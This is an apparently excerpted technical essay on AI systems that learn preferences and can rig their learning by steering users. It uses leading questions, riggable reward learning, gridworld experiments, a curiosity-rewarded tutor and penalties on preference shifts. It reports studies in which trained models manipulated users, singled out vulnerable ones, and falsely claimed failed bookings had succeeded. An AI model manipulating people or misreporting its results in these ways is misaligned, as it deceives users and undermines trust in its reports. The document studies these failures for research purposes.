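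| | No question | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score by the resulting preferences | 5 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Average score by the original preferences | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Information about the original preference | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.31 bits |
| Uncertainty left about the resulting preference | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A more persuasive question widens the gap between the two averages. If it converts a fraction $f$ of the people with the hard preference, the average is $7 + 3f$ by the resulting preferences and $7 - 2f$ by the original ones. Converting all of them raises the first average to 10, the maximum, and lowers the second to 5, the same as not asking.

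Nobody in this example lies or makes a mistake, and the people who switched enjoy their cabins. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case without a leading question. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction does better by easing her worries about her health than by holding her to the plan, and she does end up satisfied.

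If developers train the assistant by trial and error, it can learn to favor one kind of question because higher scores tend to follow, without having a theory of how to influence people. It also doesn't need to plan far ahead, because the gain comes with the next booking. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, influence brought a gain only from the third step.

Whether 6 is a fair score for the leading question depends on whether the question changed what the people who switched wanted or helped them discover it. If picturing the morning made them realize that they had wanted quiet all along, their cabins should score the full 10, and the leading question would be worth 8.5 after all. The assistant's records would look the same in both cases.

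### Choosing questions for information instead

In the example, a learner that chooses questions for what they reveal is safer than one that chooses them for satisfaction, but only if the information is about the preference Ruth had before the question.

The information that an answer carries about her original preference is the uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the original preference were already known:

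$$I = H(\text{answer}) - H(\text{answer} \mid \text{original preference})$$

For the neutral question this is $1 - 0 = 1$ bit, the most that a choice between two equally likely preferences allows. For the leading question it is $0.81 - 0.50 = 0.31$ bits. If Ruth answers "city", the assistant can be sure she wanted the city from the start. If she answers "cabin", as 75% of people do, there is still a one in three chance she originally wanted the city. A learner that maximized this quantity would ask the neutral question.

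It would have no reason to do so if it were rewarded for having little uncertainty left about what Ruth wants now, because both questions leave none. When answers are less reliable, the leading question earns more. If people report their current preference correctly only 73% of the time, the assistant has an average of 0.84 bits of uncertainty left after a neutral question and 0.69 after the leading one. The leading question leaves less uncertainty because it makes people's preferences more alike, even though its answer gives the assistant less information (0.12 bits against 0.16). At the extreme, a question that converted everyone to the cabin would leave no uncertainty, even if the assistant ignored the answer.

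Standard methods of active learning don't separate these quantities, because they are the same when preferences stay fixed. A designer who writes "reduce uncertainty about the user" may choose one of them without noticing. The learner can reduce its uncertainty either by finding out what the person wants or by making the person predictable.

### The child who chooses a parent to ask

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give a general theory of learners that can influence what they learn. In their main example, a child cannot decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, who always gives a definite answer, and adopts that answer as the goal. Banking is assumed to be the easier way to earn reward, so the child gets a reward of 10 under the banker reward function $R_B$ and 1 under the doctor reward function $R_D$.

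The theory needs a few symbols. A history $h$ is everything the learner has done and observed, such as "asked the mother, who said banker". A policy $\pi$ is here just a choice of which parent to ask. The prior $\xi$ gives the probability of each possible world $\mu$. The learning process $\rho$ gives the probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ that $R$ is the right reward function after history $h$. Averaging over everything that could happen under a policy gives the reward function that the learner should expect to end up with:

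$$\bar R_\pi = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$$

The process is unriggable if $\bar R_\pi$ is the same for every policy, both at the start and from any later point in the history. Otherwise it is riggable, because the learner can use its actions to push the expected result in a chosen direction.

A process is uninfluenceable if it meets a stricter condition. There must be a rule $\eta$ that says which reward function is right in each possible world, whatever the learner does, and learning must consist only of working out which world is the real one:

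$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

The child follows the same procedure throughout, but whether the procedure can be rigged depends on what the parents would say:

| Prior | Expected result of asking the mother | Expected result of asking the father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\xi_1$: both say banker or both say doctor, 50% each | Half $R_B$, half $R_D$ | Half $R_B$, half $R_D$ | Uninfluenceable |
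| $\xi_2$: all four pairs of answers are equally likely | Half $R_B$, half $R_D$ | Half $R_B$, half $R_D$ | Unriggable but influenceable |
| $\xi_3$: the mother says banker and the father says doctor | $R_B$ | $R_D$ | Riggable |

Under $\xi_1$, the parents' shared opinion is a fact about the world, and the child discovers it by asking either of them. Under $\xi_3$, the child already knows what each parent would answer, so it chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues remark that this is not really learning.

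In the middle case, suppose some rule $\eta$ did fix the right career in every world, and take the world where the mother would say banker and the father doctor. A child who asks the mother hears "banker" and becomes certain of $R_B$. This world is still possible after that answer, so $\eta$ must make $R_B$ right in it. Likewise, a child who asks the father hears "doctor" and becomes certain of $R_D$, so $\eta$ must make $R_D$ right in the same world. No rule can do both, so the career the child ends up with in that world depends on which parent it asks, even though the choice of parent doesn't favour either career on average.

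Unriggable processes can still go wrong if the learner can swap its possible goals, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a chess player that arranges to be rewarded for losing. They also prove that for any unriggable process, one can build an uninfluenceable process, over a large enough set of worlds, that has the same expected reward function after every history and therefore the same best policies. This construction can produce odd reward functions. For $\xi_2$, if both parents would answer "banker", it gives $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$, which neither parent would recognize as their advice. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an unriggable process tracks anything a person wants.

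### Why learning about a fixed fact cannot be pushed

A learner that updates its beliefs correctly about something it can't change has no way to move them in a preferred direction on average. Whatever question $q$ it asks, the probabilities it expects to hold afterwards average out to the ones it holds now:

$$\sum_{y} P(y \mid q)\, P(R \mid y, q) = P(R)$$

Here $y$ is the answer. Any answer that would raise the learner's confidence in $R$ is balanced by others that would lower it. A sequence of estimates with this property is called a martingale. The learner can choose a question that will move its beliefs a lot or a little, but it can't choose the direction.

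This holds even for slanted wording, provided the learner accounts for the slant. Suppose that the word "peaceful" makes half of the people who want the city say "cabin", without changing what they want. There is a 75% chance that Ruth will say "cabin", and a learner that accounts for the effect will then assign a probability of only two-thirds to her wanting one. If she says "city", that probability will be 0. The average is $0.75 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.25 \times 0 = 0.5$, the same as before the question. With the scores from the first example, the slanted question is worth 6 and the neutral one 7, so the learner has no reason to slant its questions.

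If the learner takes answers at face value, its average belief that Ruth wants the cabin rises to 75% and it expects a score of 8.5. A response effect then creates the same incentive as an induced preference shift. A better response model would remove the incentive in this case, but not if the question really changed what Ruth wants and the learner's goal were to serve her resulting preference. The expected reward function would then be half cabin and half city after a neutral question but three quarters cabin after the leading one, so the process would be riggable even if the learner was always right about what she wants now.

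### Accepting less reward under every goal

Rigging can make a learner lose reward. Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if, at some point, another policy is guaranteed to bring more reward under every reward function the learner might end up with.

Suppose the child whose mother will say "banker" and whose father will say "doctor" loses 1 point for asking the mother, under either reward function. The child still asks her, because that gives a reward of $10 - 1 = 9$, while asking the father gives 1. But asking the mother is worse under both reward functions. Under the banker reward function, the child can get 9 after asking her and 10 after asking the father. Under the doctor reward function, the child can get 0 after asking her and 1 after asking the father. The child accepts the penalty because asking the mother sets the goal to banker, which offers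 a higher reward.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that this behaviour is tied to rigging in general. A learner with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty when it follows its best policy. For a riggable process, there is always some relabelling of the reward functions that makes its best policy do so. A relabelling replaces each candidate reward function with another and leaves the learning process otherwise the same. (It has to preserve weighted averages, so a half-and-half mixture of two functions becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements.)

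The relabelling limits what we can conclude from the theorem about any particular system. A riggable learner may behave sensibly with the rewards it has, but its good behaviour depends on those rewards, so developers who test it with one set can't assume that it will behave as well with another. In the weekend example, the assistant would choose the leading question over the neutral one even if it annoyed Ruth by up to 1.5 points more, the difference between 8.5 and 7.

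### Three failures in a small gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues then trained simple agents on a version of the example. Each agent moves around a four-by-three grid. Money lies just north of its starting square and a stethoscope just south. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The money is worth 10 under the banker reward function, and the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor reward function. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1 under both.

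The standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. If it asks neither, its reward function is half banker and half doctor. The researchers compared it with a benchmark agent whose correct reward function is what the mother would say if asked, whether or not it asks her (a simple form of counterfactual learning). They used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and repeated each setup 1,000 times. These are the values of the policies that the agents learned:

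| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its own score | Its score by the mother's answer | Benchmark agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

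In the first row, training has made the mother's answer completely predictable, so asking her provides no information. The benchmark agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent takes four extra turns to ask her anyway, because its reward function becomes fully "banker" only if the history includes her answer.

In the second row, the agent avoids asking a question even though asking would benefit its owner. Either parent would say "doctor", which would leave the agent with a goal worth at most 1 point. If it doesn't ask, it can take the money and count half of the 10 points. This failure depends on the rule for an agent that never asks. If not asking meant earning nothing from either item, the agent would do better to visit the father and fetch the stethoscope, for a score of 0.7. Designers of real systems have to decide what a system should assume when a person has said nothing,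 and a generous default can let the system score higher by not asking.

In the third row, the agent asks the father because he is closer, with a round trip of three turns instead of five. Its own score is slightly higher than the benchmark's. Judged by the mother's answer, though, it pursues the wrong career half the time, and its average falls to 2.45. This comparison is the least conclusive of the three. The mother's answer is correct only because the researchers chose it as the benchmark, and if they had chosen the father's, the standard agent would have been right every time. The result does show that an agent can choose to ask the person who is quicker to reach when another person's answer is the one that matters.

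When the parents always agree, both agents ask the father and score 5.2, so there is nothing to exploit.

The experiments use a world with 36 states and a learning rule built to be exploitable. They confirm that an ordinary reinforcement learner finds the failures that the theory predicts, but they do not estimate how often such failures would occur in systems that people use.

### Choosing whom to ask and changing the person asked

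Neither parent in the gridworld changes their mind, so the agent gains by choosing among existing answers. In the weekend example, the leading question changes the answer itself. The definition of riggability covers both cases because it depends only on whether the learner's actions affect the expected result.

For Ruth, being asked selectively is very different from having her preferences changed. Suppose she wants quiet on Friday evenings, when she is tired, and company by Monday. An assistant that always asks on Fridays will get the answer "cabin" every time and can then treat cabins as her settled taste, even though it hasn't changed what she wants. Someone who doubted the result could ask her on a Monday and find that she still wants company. If the assistant had instead changed her preference, she would say "cabin" on Monday too, and the check would seem to confirm that the assistant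 had been right from the start.

Developers can prevent selection by fixing who answers and when, or by asking everyone and combining the answers under a rule the system can't alter. Neither measure stops the system from changing people's preferences through its questions.

A learner that serves many users may gain most by combining the two, asking leading questions only of people who are easily led. Its average effect on preferences would then be small, and most users would report that the learner asked them nothing unusual.

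### When the incentive is absent

A learner has an incentive to steer people's preferences only if it can choose which questions to ask and its score improves when people become easier to satisfy or predict. Even without that incentive, its questions may change people's preferences.

If people write all of the queries before the system starts, the system can't choose a leading one. For example, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted questions that would make annotators judge paths by a particular standard, so they proposed candidates and chose among them by ranked-choice vote. The winning questions were meant to steer answers, but no learner could adjust them to make its own task easier. This protection weakens if a company tries ten questionnaires and keeps the one its satisfied customers like best, because the company's selection then favours leading questions even though the software chooses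 nothing.

A fixed questionnaire also does not restrict the system's other actions. An assistant could ask Ruth only neutral questions and still change her tastes through the bookings it makes.

The other possibility is to let the learner choose its questions but reward it for something it cannot affect. The learner that maximized information about Ruth's original preference is one example, and training with simulated users can be another. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), researchers generated questions about user profiles, removed the matching information from those profiles, and used the results to fine-tune a language model to ask better questions. A simulator then answered the model's questions from a given profile. A leading question would gain the model nothing there, since its questions cannot change the profile.

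Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, go further by letting questions affect what simulated shoppers know about their own tastes. They argue that people often lack complete preferences, and that treating every user as an expert who can answer anything rewards an agent for bombarding them with questions. In their model, a shopper has a target item but at first knows only some of the features that make it right. A plain question is enough to make the shopper aware of a feature such as price, but other features require examples, and technical ones require an explanation. At the end, the shopper picks one of five recommended items, and the agent succeeds only if that item is the target.

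The agents did badly at this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the full preferences at the start, but after five turns of conversation it and the shopper succeeded together only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested scored above 56% in any product category. The target is fixed, so an agent can't raise its score by persuading shoppers to want something easier to find. The benchmark rewards agents for helping people form preferences, on the assumption that people can form only the right ones.

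A study with 25 people shows why that assumption matters. Saracay and colleagues asked each person about ten features of a sweater and offered examples or an explanation to anyone who was unsure. Every participant needed help with at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The study did not test whether different examples would have led the same people to different preferences. If so, an agent that chooses the examples partly chooses the preference. For a person who had no view at first, there would also be no original preference to score the agent against, so the second row of the weekend table would be blank.

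### A teacher that made its students predictable

The experiment closest to the problem of choosing questions is in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a language model to teach simulated students. Some students preferred stories and others hands-on activities, and the model wasn't told which kind it was teaching. Besides the usual reward for a good conversation, it received a bonus at each turn based on how well a second model could predict the student's type from the conversation so far.

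The researchers compared several versions of the bonus. If $b(u)$ is the predicted probability of type $u$, $u^*$ is the student's true type, and there are two types, then two of these versions are

$$\text{accuracy: } b(u^*) - \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{certainty: } \sum_u b(u)\log b(u) + \log 2$$

The accuracy bonus is high only when the prediction is right, while the certainty bonus is high whenever the second model is confident, even if it is wrong.

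Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then compared conversations and judged which teacher had adapted better to the student. The table shows how often each trained teacher beat one trained without a bonus:

| Bonus for the teacher | Students who prefer stories | Students who prefer activities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.5% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Certainty | 0.5% | 96% | 48% |
| Movement in the prediction | 66.5% | 81.5% | 74% |

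The teacher that was rewarded for certainty treated nearly everyone as a hands-on learner. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and say the teacher was trying to convince the second model that the student belonged to one type. In one conversation, a student said they loved stories and games. The teacher replied that it preferred hands-on learning too, although the student had not expressed that preference, and proposed building experiments. The student agreed and added that they learned best by doing.

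This resembles the learner that reduces uncertainty by making people predictable. Anyone who looked only at the 48% average, without separating the two kinds of student, would also have missed the problem. Measures of general quality would have been even more misleading. When Gemini judged the conversations on clarity, enthusiasm and participation, without being told the student's preferred style, the certainty-trained teacher beat the one without a bonus 65% of the time. It did so even with students who preferred stories.

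The movement bonus rewarded changes in the prediction in either direction and did not produce the same collapse. This is weak evidence for the distinction between learning from an answer and ending up certain. A learner could collect the bonus by moving the prediction back and forth, and the teacher trained on it won only 33% of the comparisons of general quality.

The experiment does not show that the teacher changed anyone's preference. A small language model instructed to keep to one style played the students, and such models often agree with whatever the other speaker proposes. The mathematical setup treats a student's type as fixed throughout the conversation. Wan and colleagues also attribute part of the behaviour to the ordinary reward for good conversation, which was the same for both kinds of student. The teacher chose everything it said, including lessons and praise, so the result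 can't isolate the effect of its questions.

The researchers' remedy is to use accuracy instead of certainty. This works in a simulation because they assign the true type themselves. With real people, someone would have to find out the true type by asking, before the system had a chance to change the answer.

### Models trained on users' approval

Other experiments reward language models for users' approval without asking the models to learn preferences. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The users talked about personal problems, asked for help with bookings, wanted advice about risky decisions or raised political topics. The model behaved well at first in almost all of these settings, but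 within a few rounds of training it encouraged drug use and theft when users would approve, and agreed with extreme political opinions.

Two of the settings resemble the leading question. In one, a user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking for the first time. The simulation assumes that users who do it enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. It earned better ratings by changing what users did. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic.

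In the other, the model's booking tool fails, and users tend to give bad ratings if they hear about the error. The model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it asked whether the user was sure about going to New York in such weather, or requested more details as if nothing had gone wrong. Approval shaped these questions, but they served to avoid a complaint rather than to learn what the user wanted.

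The researchers also tested whether the model would single out vulnerable users. They set up the conversations about personal problems so that only 2% of users were likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and behaved properly with almost everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change. This supports the concern that a learner could save its leading questions for people who are easily influenced.

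Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety data, even up to 75% of the training data, made little difference to the harm, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings but led it to talk users out of travelling instead, which is a subtler form of influence and seems harder to detect.

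These results come from conversations of one or two turns with simulated users, and the researchers decided how those users would respond to influence. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly. In trials with up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not increase much, so the experiments provide little evidence about slow influence over many conversations.

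In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a model to predict which chatbot replies would receive a heart emoji. They then used its predictions as one of three rewards to train the chatbot, alongside helpfulness and safety. In live tests with randomly assigned users, a small weight on hearts raised their frequency by 9.7% and a larger one raised it by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and with too much weight on hearts it began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

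Users may have given more hearts because the replies were better, because a warm goodbye prompts people to tap a heart, or because they had come to want warmer conversations. Only the last would be an induced preference shift, and Han and colleagues did not measure preferences separately. Their reward was also based on reactions to single replies, which people gave to only about 0.1% of messages, so it would detect a slow change in taste poorly, if at all.

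Feedback from real users may even discourage a model from asking questions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, found that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and reacted only to the final answer. Models trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over questions. The developers judged the predictions too easy to exploit for direct training and used them only as an additional score for ranking candidate replies. A chatbot trained directly on these predictions would resemble the gridworld agent that earned more by not asking, though for a different reason. Crediting the question with part of the approval for the final answer would correct this bias, but it would also reward questions that make the final answer easier to approve of.

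None of these experiments tests how a learner chooses its questions. No published study appears to have trained a language model to choose preference questions, rewarded it for people's later satisfaction and allowed the questions to change what those people want. Such a study could use simulated users whose preferences change by a known rule, and give the model a fixed list of neutral and leading questions. One copy of the model would be rewarded for satisfying the preferences users have after the questions, and another for satisfying their original preferences. If only the first copy came to favour leading questions, the researchers could attribute this to the reward, since the two training runs would otherwise be the same.

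## Penalizing induced shifts

A learner rewarded only for satisfying people's original preferences would gain nothing from asking leading questions, but it would also keep serving those preferences after people no longer held them. In 2022, alongside their forecasting method, Carroll and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the system is still rewarded for engagement but penalized for shifting people's preferences away from a trajectory the designers trust. Engagement in their work means how much people value the items they choose.

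### Safe shifts

Nobody can list every kind of harmful preference change, so Carroll and colleagues ask designers to name a few ways preferences could change over time that seem acceptable. They call these safe shifts and treat large departures from them as suspect. Because the list can leave out other acceptable changes, a large departure is a reason to investigate a system but doesn't prove that it does harm.

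The researchers use two baselines, one of which is the person's initial preferences, held constant. If Ruth wanted lively weekends when she first used the assistant, any later taste for quiet counts as a departure. They call this baseline "very crude", because people often change for reasons unrelated to a recommender.

The other baseline is the natural preference shift, the change that would have occurred without the system. Ideally, this would be how someone's tastes developed if she knew about all the available content and could take it all in. No such person exists to provide data, so the researchers use a recommender that picks slates at random instead. Its slates follow the overall mix of available content and don't respond to anything the user does.

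### A distance measured in enjoyment

To compare the preferences a system produces with those on a safe path, Carroll and colleagues look at the items the person chose and score each one twice:

$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t E\big[\,x_t \cdot u_t^{\pi} - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\,\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the recommender, $x_t$ is the item chosen at step $t$, $u_t^{\pi}$ is the person's preferences at that step, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what her preferences would have been on the safe path. Each dot product is the item's value under one of these sets of preferences. If Ruth now scores her cabin weekend 9 but would have scored it 3 on the safe path, that weekend adds 6 to the distance.

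The training objective is total engagement minus the distance from each baseline, with weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$:

$$\sum_t E\big[x_t \cdot u_t^{\pi}\big] - \nu_1 D(u^{\pi}, u_0) - \nu_2 D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{nat}})$$

where $u_0$ stands for the initial preferences and $u^{\text{nat}}$ for the natural ones. Substituting the definition of $D$ and collecting terms gives

$$\sum_t E\big[(1 - \nu_1 - \nu_2)\; x_t \cdot u_t^{\pi} \;+\; \nu_1\; x_t \cdot u_0 \;+\; \nu_2\; x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{nat}}\big]$$

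Subtracting the penalty is the same as scoring every item by a weighted average of the person's current opinion, her opinion at the start, and the opinion she would have come to hold, as long as none of the weights is negative. The three weights add up to 1, so if $\nu_1 + \nu_2$ exceeds 1, the weight on her current opinion is negative and the system gains by making her dislike what she gets.

The formula therefore penalizes a shift only through the items the user chooses. In the researchers' simulation, items and preferences are points on a circle, and an item's value is the cosine of the angle between it and the user's preference. Suppose a user's preference moves from 0° to 60°. If she then chooses items at 60°, each is worth 1 by her new preference and 0.5 by her initial one, so each adds 0.5 to the distance. If she chooses items at 30°, each is worth 0.87 by both preferences, so the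 distance is zero even though her preference has still moved 60°.

The average also still rewards some shifts. Suppose Ruth already likes cabins and would score one 6. The assistant's questions make her adore them, and she now scores the same cabin 10. With equal weights on her current and initial preferences, the average rises from 6 to 8, so the assistant keeps half of what it gains by intensifying her taste. Designers can remove this gain only by giving her current preferences no weight. This form of the problem could not appear with the simulated users, because their preferences differed in direction but never in strength.

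Carroll and colleagues describe the weighted sum as a way to hedge between several reasonable definitions of value. They also note that designers could easily substitute another distance for the one they use.

### Results with simulated users

The researchers tested the penalty on the simulated users from their forecasting experiments. They had designed this environment to reward manipulation. A system gets the most engagement by moving users toward 270°, where they choose most consistently, whereas most users shown random slates drift toward 80°.

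They trained two kinds of recommender, each with and without the penalty. One kind optimized only the next choice, and the other used reinforcement learning to optimize the whole sequence. The penalized versions gave equal weight to the three scores. To separate the merits of the penalty from errors in forecasting, the researchers first let the systems train directly on the simulated users and used the true rules of preference change to compute every score. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated users:

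| Preferences used to score the chosen items | Next choice only, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Next choice only, penalized | Long-term, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induced by the system (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term system earned the most engagement, but it showed items that people would on average have slightly disliked if their preferences had stayed the same or developed naturally. The penalty raised its summed score from 6.33 to 16.05 and reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction a slight cost, though a company that earns its money from engagement might disagree.

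The higher sum is weak evidence for the penalty, because the penalized systems were trained to maximize it. Two other observations are more informative. The unpenalized long-term system scored lower on the sum than the unpenalized short-term one, and neither was trained on it. This matches the researchers' plots, where the long-term system concentrated people's preferences in one region much more than the short-term system did. The plots also show that the penalized long-term system left people's preferences closer to both baselines.

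The table also shows that $D$ is not an ordinary distance, because it can be negative. For the long-term penalized system, the distance from initial preferences is $5.28 - 6.21 = -0.93$. People chose items that fit their initial preferences better than their preferences at the time they received the items, and this raises the system's score under the formula.

### When the penalty relies on estimates

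A real company would know neither its users' preferences nor the rules by which they change. The researchers therefore repeated the long-term experiment with the forecasting network in place of the simulated users. At each step of training, the network estimates what the user wanted at the start, what she wants now and what she would want after random slates, and the program computes the penalty from these estimates. (The published pseudocode adds the distance to the reward, whereas the objective in the text subtracts it. Anyone who copied the pseudocode literally would reward the shifts.)

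In the next table, each cell gives the true score, followed by the network's estimate in brackets:

| Preferences used to score the chosen items | Trained on the users, no penalty | Trained on the users, penalized | Trained in the learned simulator, no penalty | Trained in the learned simulator, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induced by the system (engagement) | 7.49 (5.58) | 5.28 (5.42) | 6.40 (6.49) | 5.48 (5.78) |
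| Initial | −0.08 (1.28) | 6.21 (5.57) | −1.24 (−0.80) | 5.61 (4.94) |
| Natural | −1.09 (2.05) | 4.57 (3.88) | −1.83 (1.48) | 4.43 (4.41) |
| Sum | 6.33 (8.91) | 16.05 (14.87) | 3.36 (7.17) | 15.52 (15.15) |

Training in the learned simulator lowered the penalized system's true sum only slightly, from 16.05 to 15.52. This is the most encouraging result in the experiment because a penalty computed from imperfect forecasts still worked on users whose preferences the network had no access to.

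The estimates are less reassuring as a safety check. They are too high for both unpenalized systems, by 2.58 and 3.81 points, and slightly too low for both penalized ones. Carroll and colleagues emphasize that the estimates preserve the order of the systems. The estimates place each penalized system above each unpenalized one, but they put the two penalized systems in the wrong order. A designer who used them to choose between a penalized and an unpenalized system would choose correctly, but one who used them to check a system against a fixed standard could go wrong. Suppose a company relies on the estimates to approve any recommender whose items would have a positive score under natural preferences. Both unpenalized systems would pass, with estimates of 2.05 and 1.48, although their true scores are negative.

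For the systems trained directly on the users, the penalty also reduces engagement by about 30%, not the estimated 3%, because the network underestimated how much engagement the unpenalized system gained by shifting users' preferences.

### How heavy the penalty has to be

The experiment used equal weights without testing others. The leading-question example shows why the choice matters. There, the neutral question scored 7 by both the resulting and the original preferences, and the leading question scored 8.5 by the resulting preferences and 6 by the original ones. Let the original preferences be the baseline, with weight $w$ for every unit of weight on the resulting ones. The neutral question wins if

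$$7 + 7w > 8.5 + 6w, \quad\text{that is, if } w > 1.5$$

With equal weights, the leading question still wins, by 14.5 to 14. In the penalty form of the objective, the leading question has a distance of 2.5, so $\nu$ must exceed 0.6 for it to lose. If Ruth's taste would have stayed the same without the assistant, the initial and natural baselines are the same. Using both, as Carroll and colleagues did, would then give her original preferences a combined weight of 2, which is just enough for the leading question to lose.

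The threshold doesn't depend on how persuasive the question is, because converting a fraction $f$ of the people with the hard preference always adds $3f$ to one average and subtracts $2f$ from the other, a ratio of 1.5. As a result, the assistant has no reason to convert anyone when the penalty is just above the threshold, but when it is just below, the best question is one that converts everybody.

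The threshold does depend on how badly the assistant serves the hard preference. If satisfying the easy preference is worth $a$ and satisfying the hard one is worth $b$, converting a person gains $a - b$ by her new preferences and loses $b$ by her old ones, so the neutral question wins only if

$$w > \frac{a - b}{b} = \frac{a}{b} - 1$$

With $a = 10$ and $b = 4$, this is 1.5. If the assistant were so bad at city trips that they were worth only 1, the baseline would need more than nine times the weight. Any fixed weight therefore gives the least protection to the people whose preferences the system serves worst, who are also the people it gains most by changing.

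Control theorists have studied a similar question for recommenders on social networks. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, represent an opinion as a number $x$, with zero as the neutral point, and the recommended content as a number $u$ on the same scale. Their recommender earns engagement when the two agree and pays for extreme opinions, for strong recommendations, and for moving people away from the opinions they would settle on without it. Unlike Carroll's formula, this last penalty applies to the opinion itself. For one user and one topic, if the undisturbed opinion is zero, the cost at each moment is

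$$(w_D + w_P)\,x^2 - w_E\,x u + w_U\,u^2$$

where $w_E$ is the weight on engagement, $w_D$ on deviation, $w_P$ on extreme opinions and $w_U$ on the strength of recommendations. The cheapest content for any given opinion is $u = w_E x / 2w_U$, which leaves a cost of

$$\left(w_D + w_P - \frac{w_E^2}{4 w_U}\right) x^2$$

If the bracket is negative, the cost keeps falling as the opinion becomes more extreme. Mariano and Frasca prove a general version of this condition for many users and topics, and recommend using it to limit how much a platform may reward engagement. The necessary penalty grows with the square of the engagement weight. With $w_E = 6$ and $w_U = 1$, the two penalties on opinions must add up to more than 9. Doubling the engagement weight raises this threshold to 36.

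Three examples show what can happen when the condition fails. In one, the penalties exactly cancel the reward. In a one-topic version with the weights above, the best policy is always to show content three times as extreme as the user's present opinion. The opinion then grows without limit while the cost stays at zero, so the problem does not show up in the objective. In another example, a best policy exists but also drives opinions to infinity. In the remaining one, some starting opinions have no best policy, because every policy can be slightly improved.

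A later paper by the same researchers, Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, adds a penalty $w_C (u - x)^2$ for content that is far from the user's current opinion. For one user, their revised condition is

$$w_D + w_P + w_C > \frac{(w_E + 2w_C)^2}{4\,(w_U + w_C)}$$

This can make up for weak penalties elsewhere, but only to a point. With $w_E = 6$ and $w_U = 1$ again, suppose the penalties on opinions add up to 6 instead of the required 9. A mismatch weight above 3 then restores the condition. If they add up to only 4, no mismatch weight is large enough. A very heavy mismatch penalty forces the recommender to mirror the user's opinion, but mirroring adds $6x^2$ in engagement and subtracts only $(4 + 1)x^2$, so extreme opinions still increase the total reward.

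These are mathematical results with small worked examples and no human data, and the model assumes that the platform knows everyone's opinions and how people influence each other. The model also lets opinions grow without limit, which makes the failures look more dramatic than they would in practice. But it supports the main point of the weekend example, which is that how heavy the penalty has to be depends on what the system stands to gain from changing people. A weight that was sufficient at launch may therefore become too low when the company starts to reward engagement more.

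### Limits instead of prices

A penalty puts a price on influence, and a system will pay it whenever the gain is large enough. In Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, the remedy is a limit. They compare the person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline policy $\pi_0$ at each step:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(E_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

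Here $\theta_t$ is the person's preference state, and $d$ is a distance measure suited to how designers represent that state. A policy is acceptable only if $\Delta(t)$ never exceeds a maximum $\delta_{\max}$ and its total over all steps stays within a budget $B$. In the weekend example, a tight enough limit would rule out the leading question no matter how well the assistant booked cabins.

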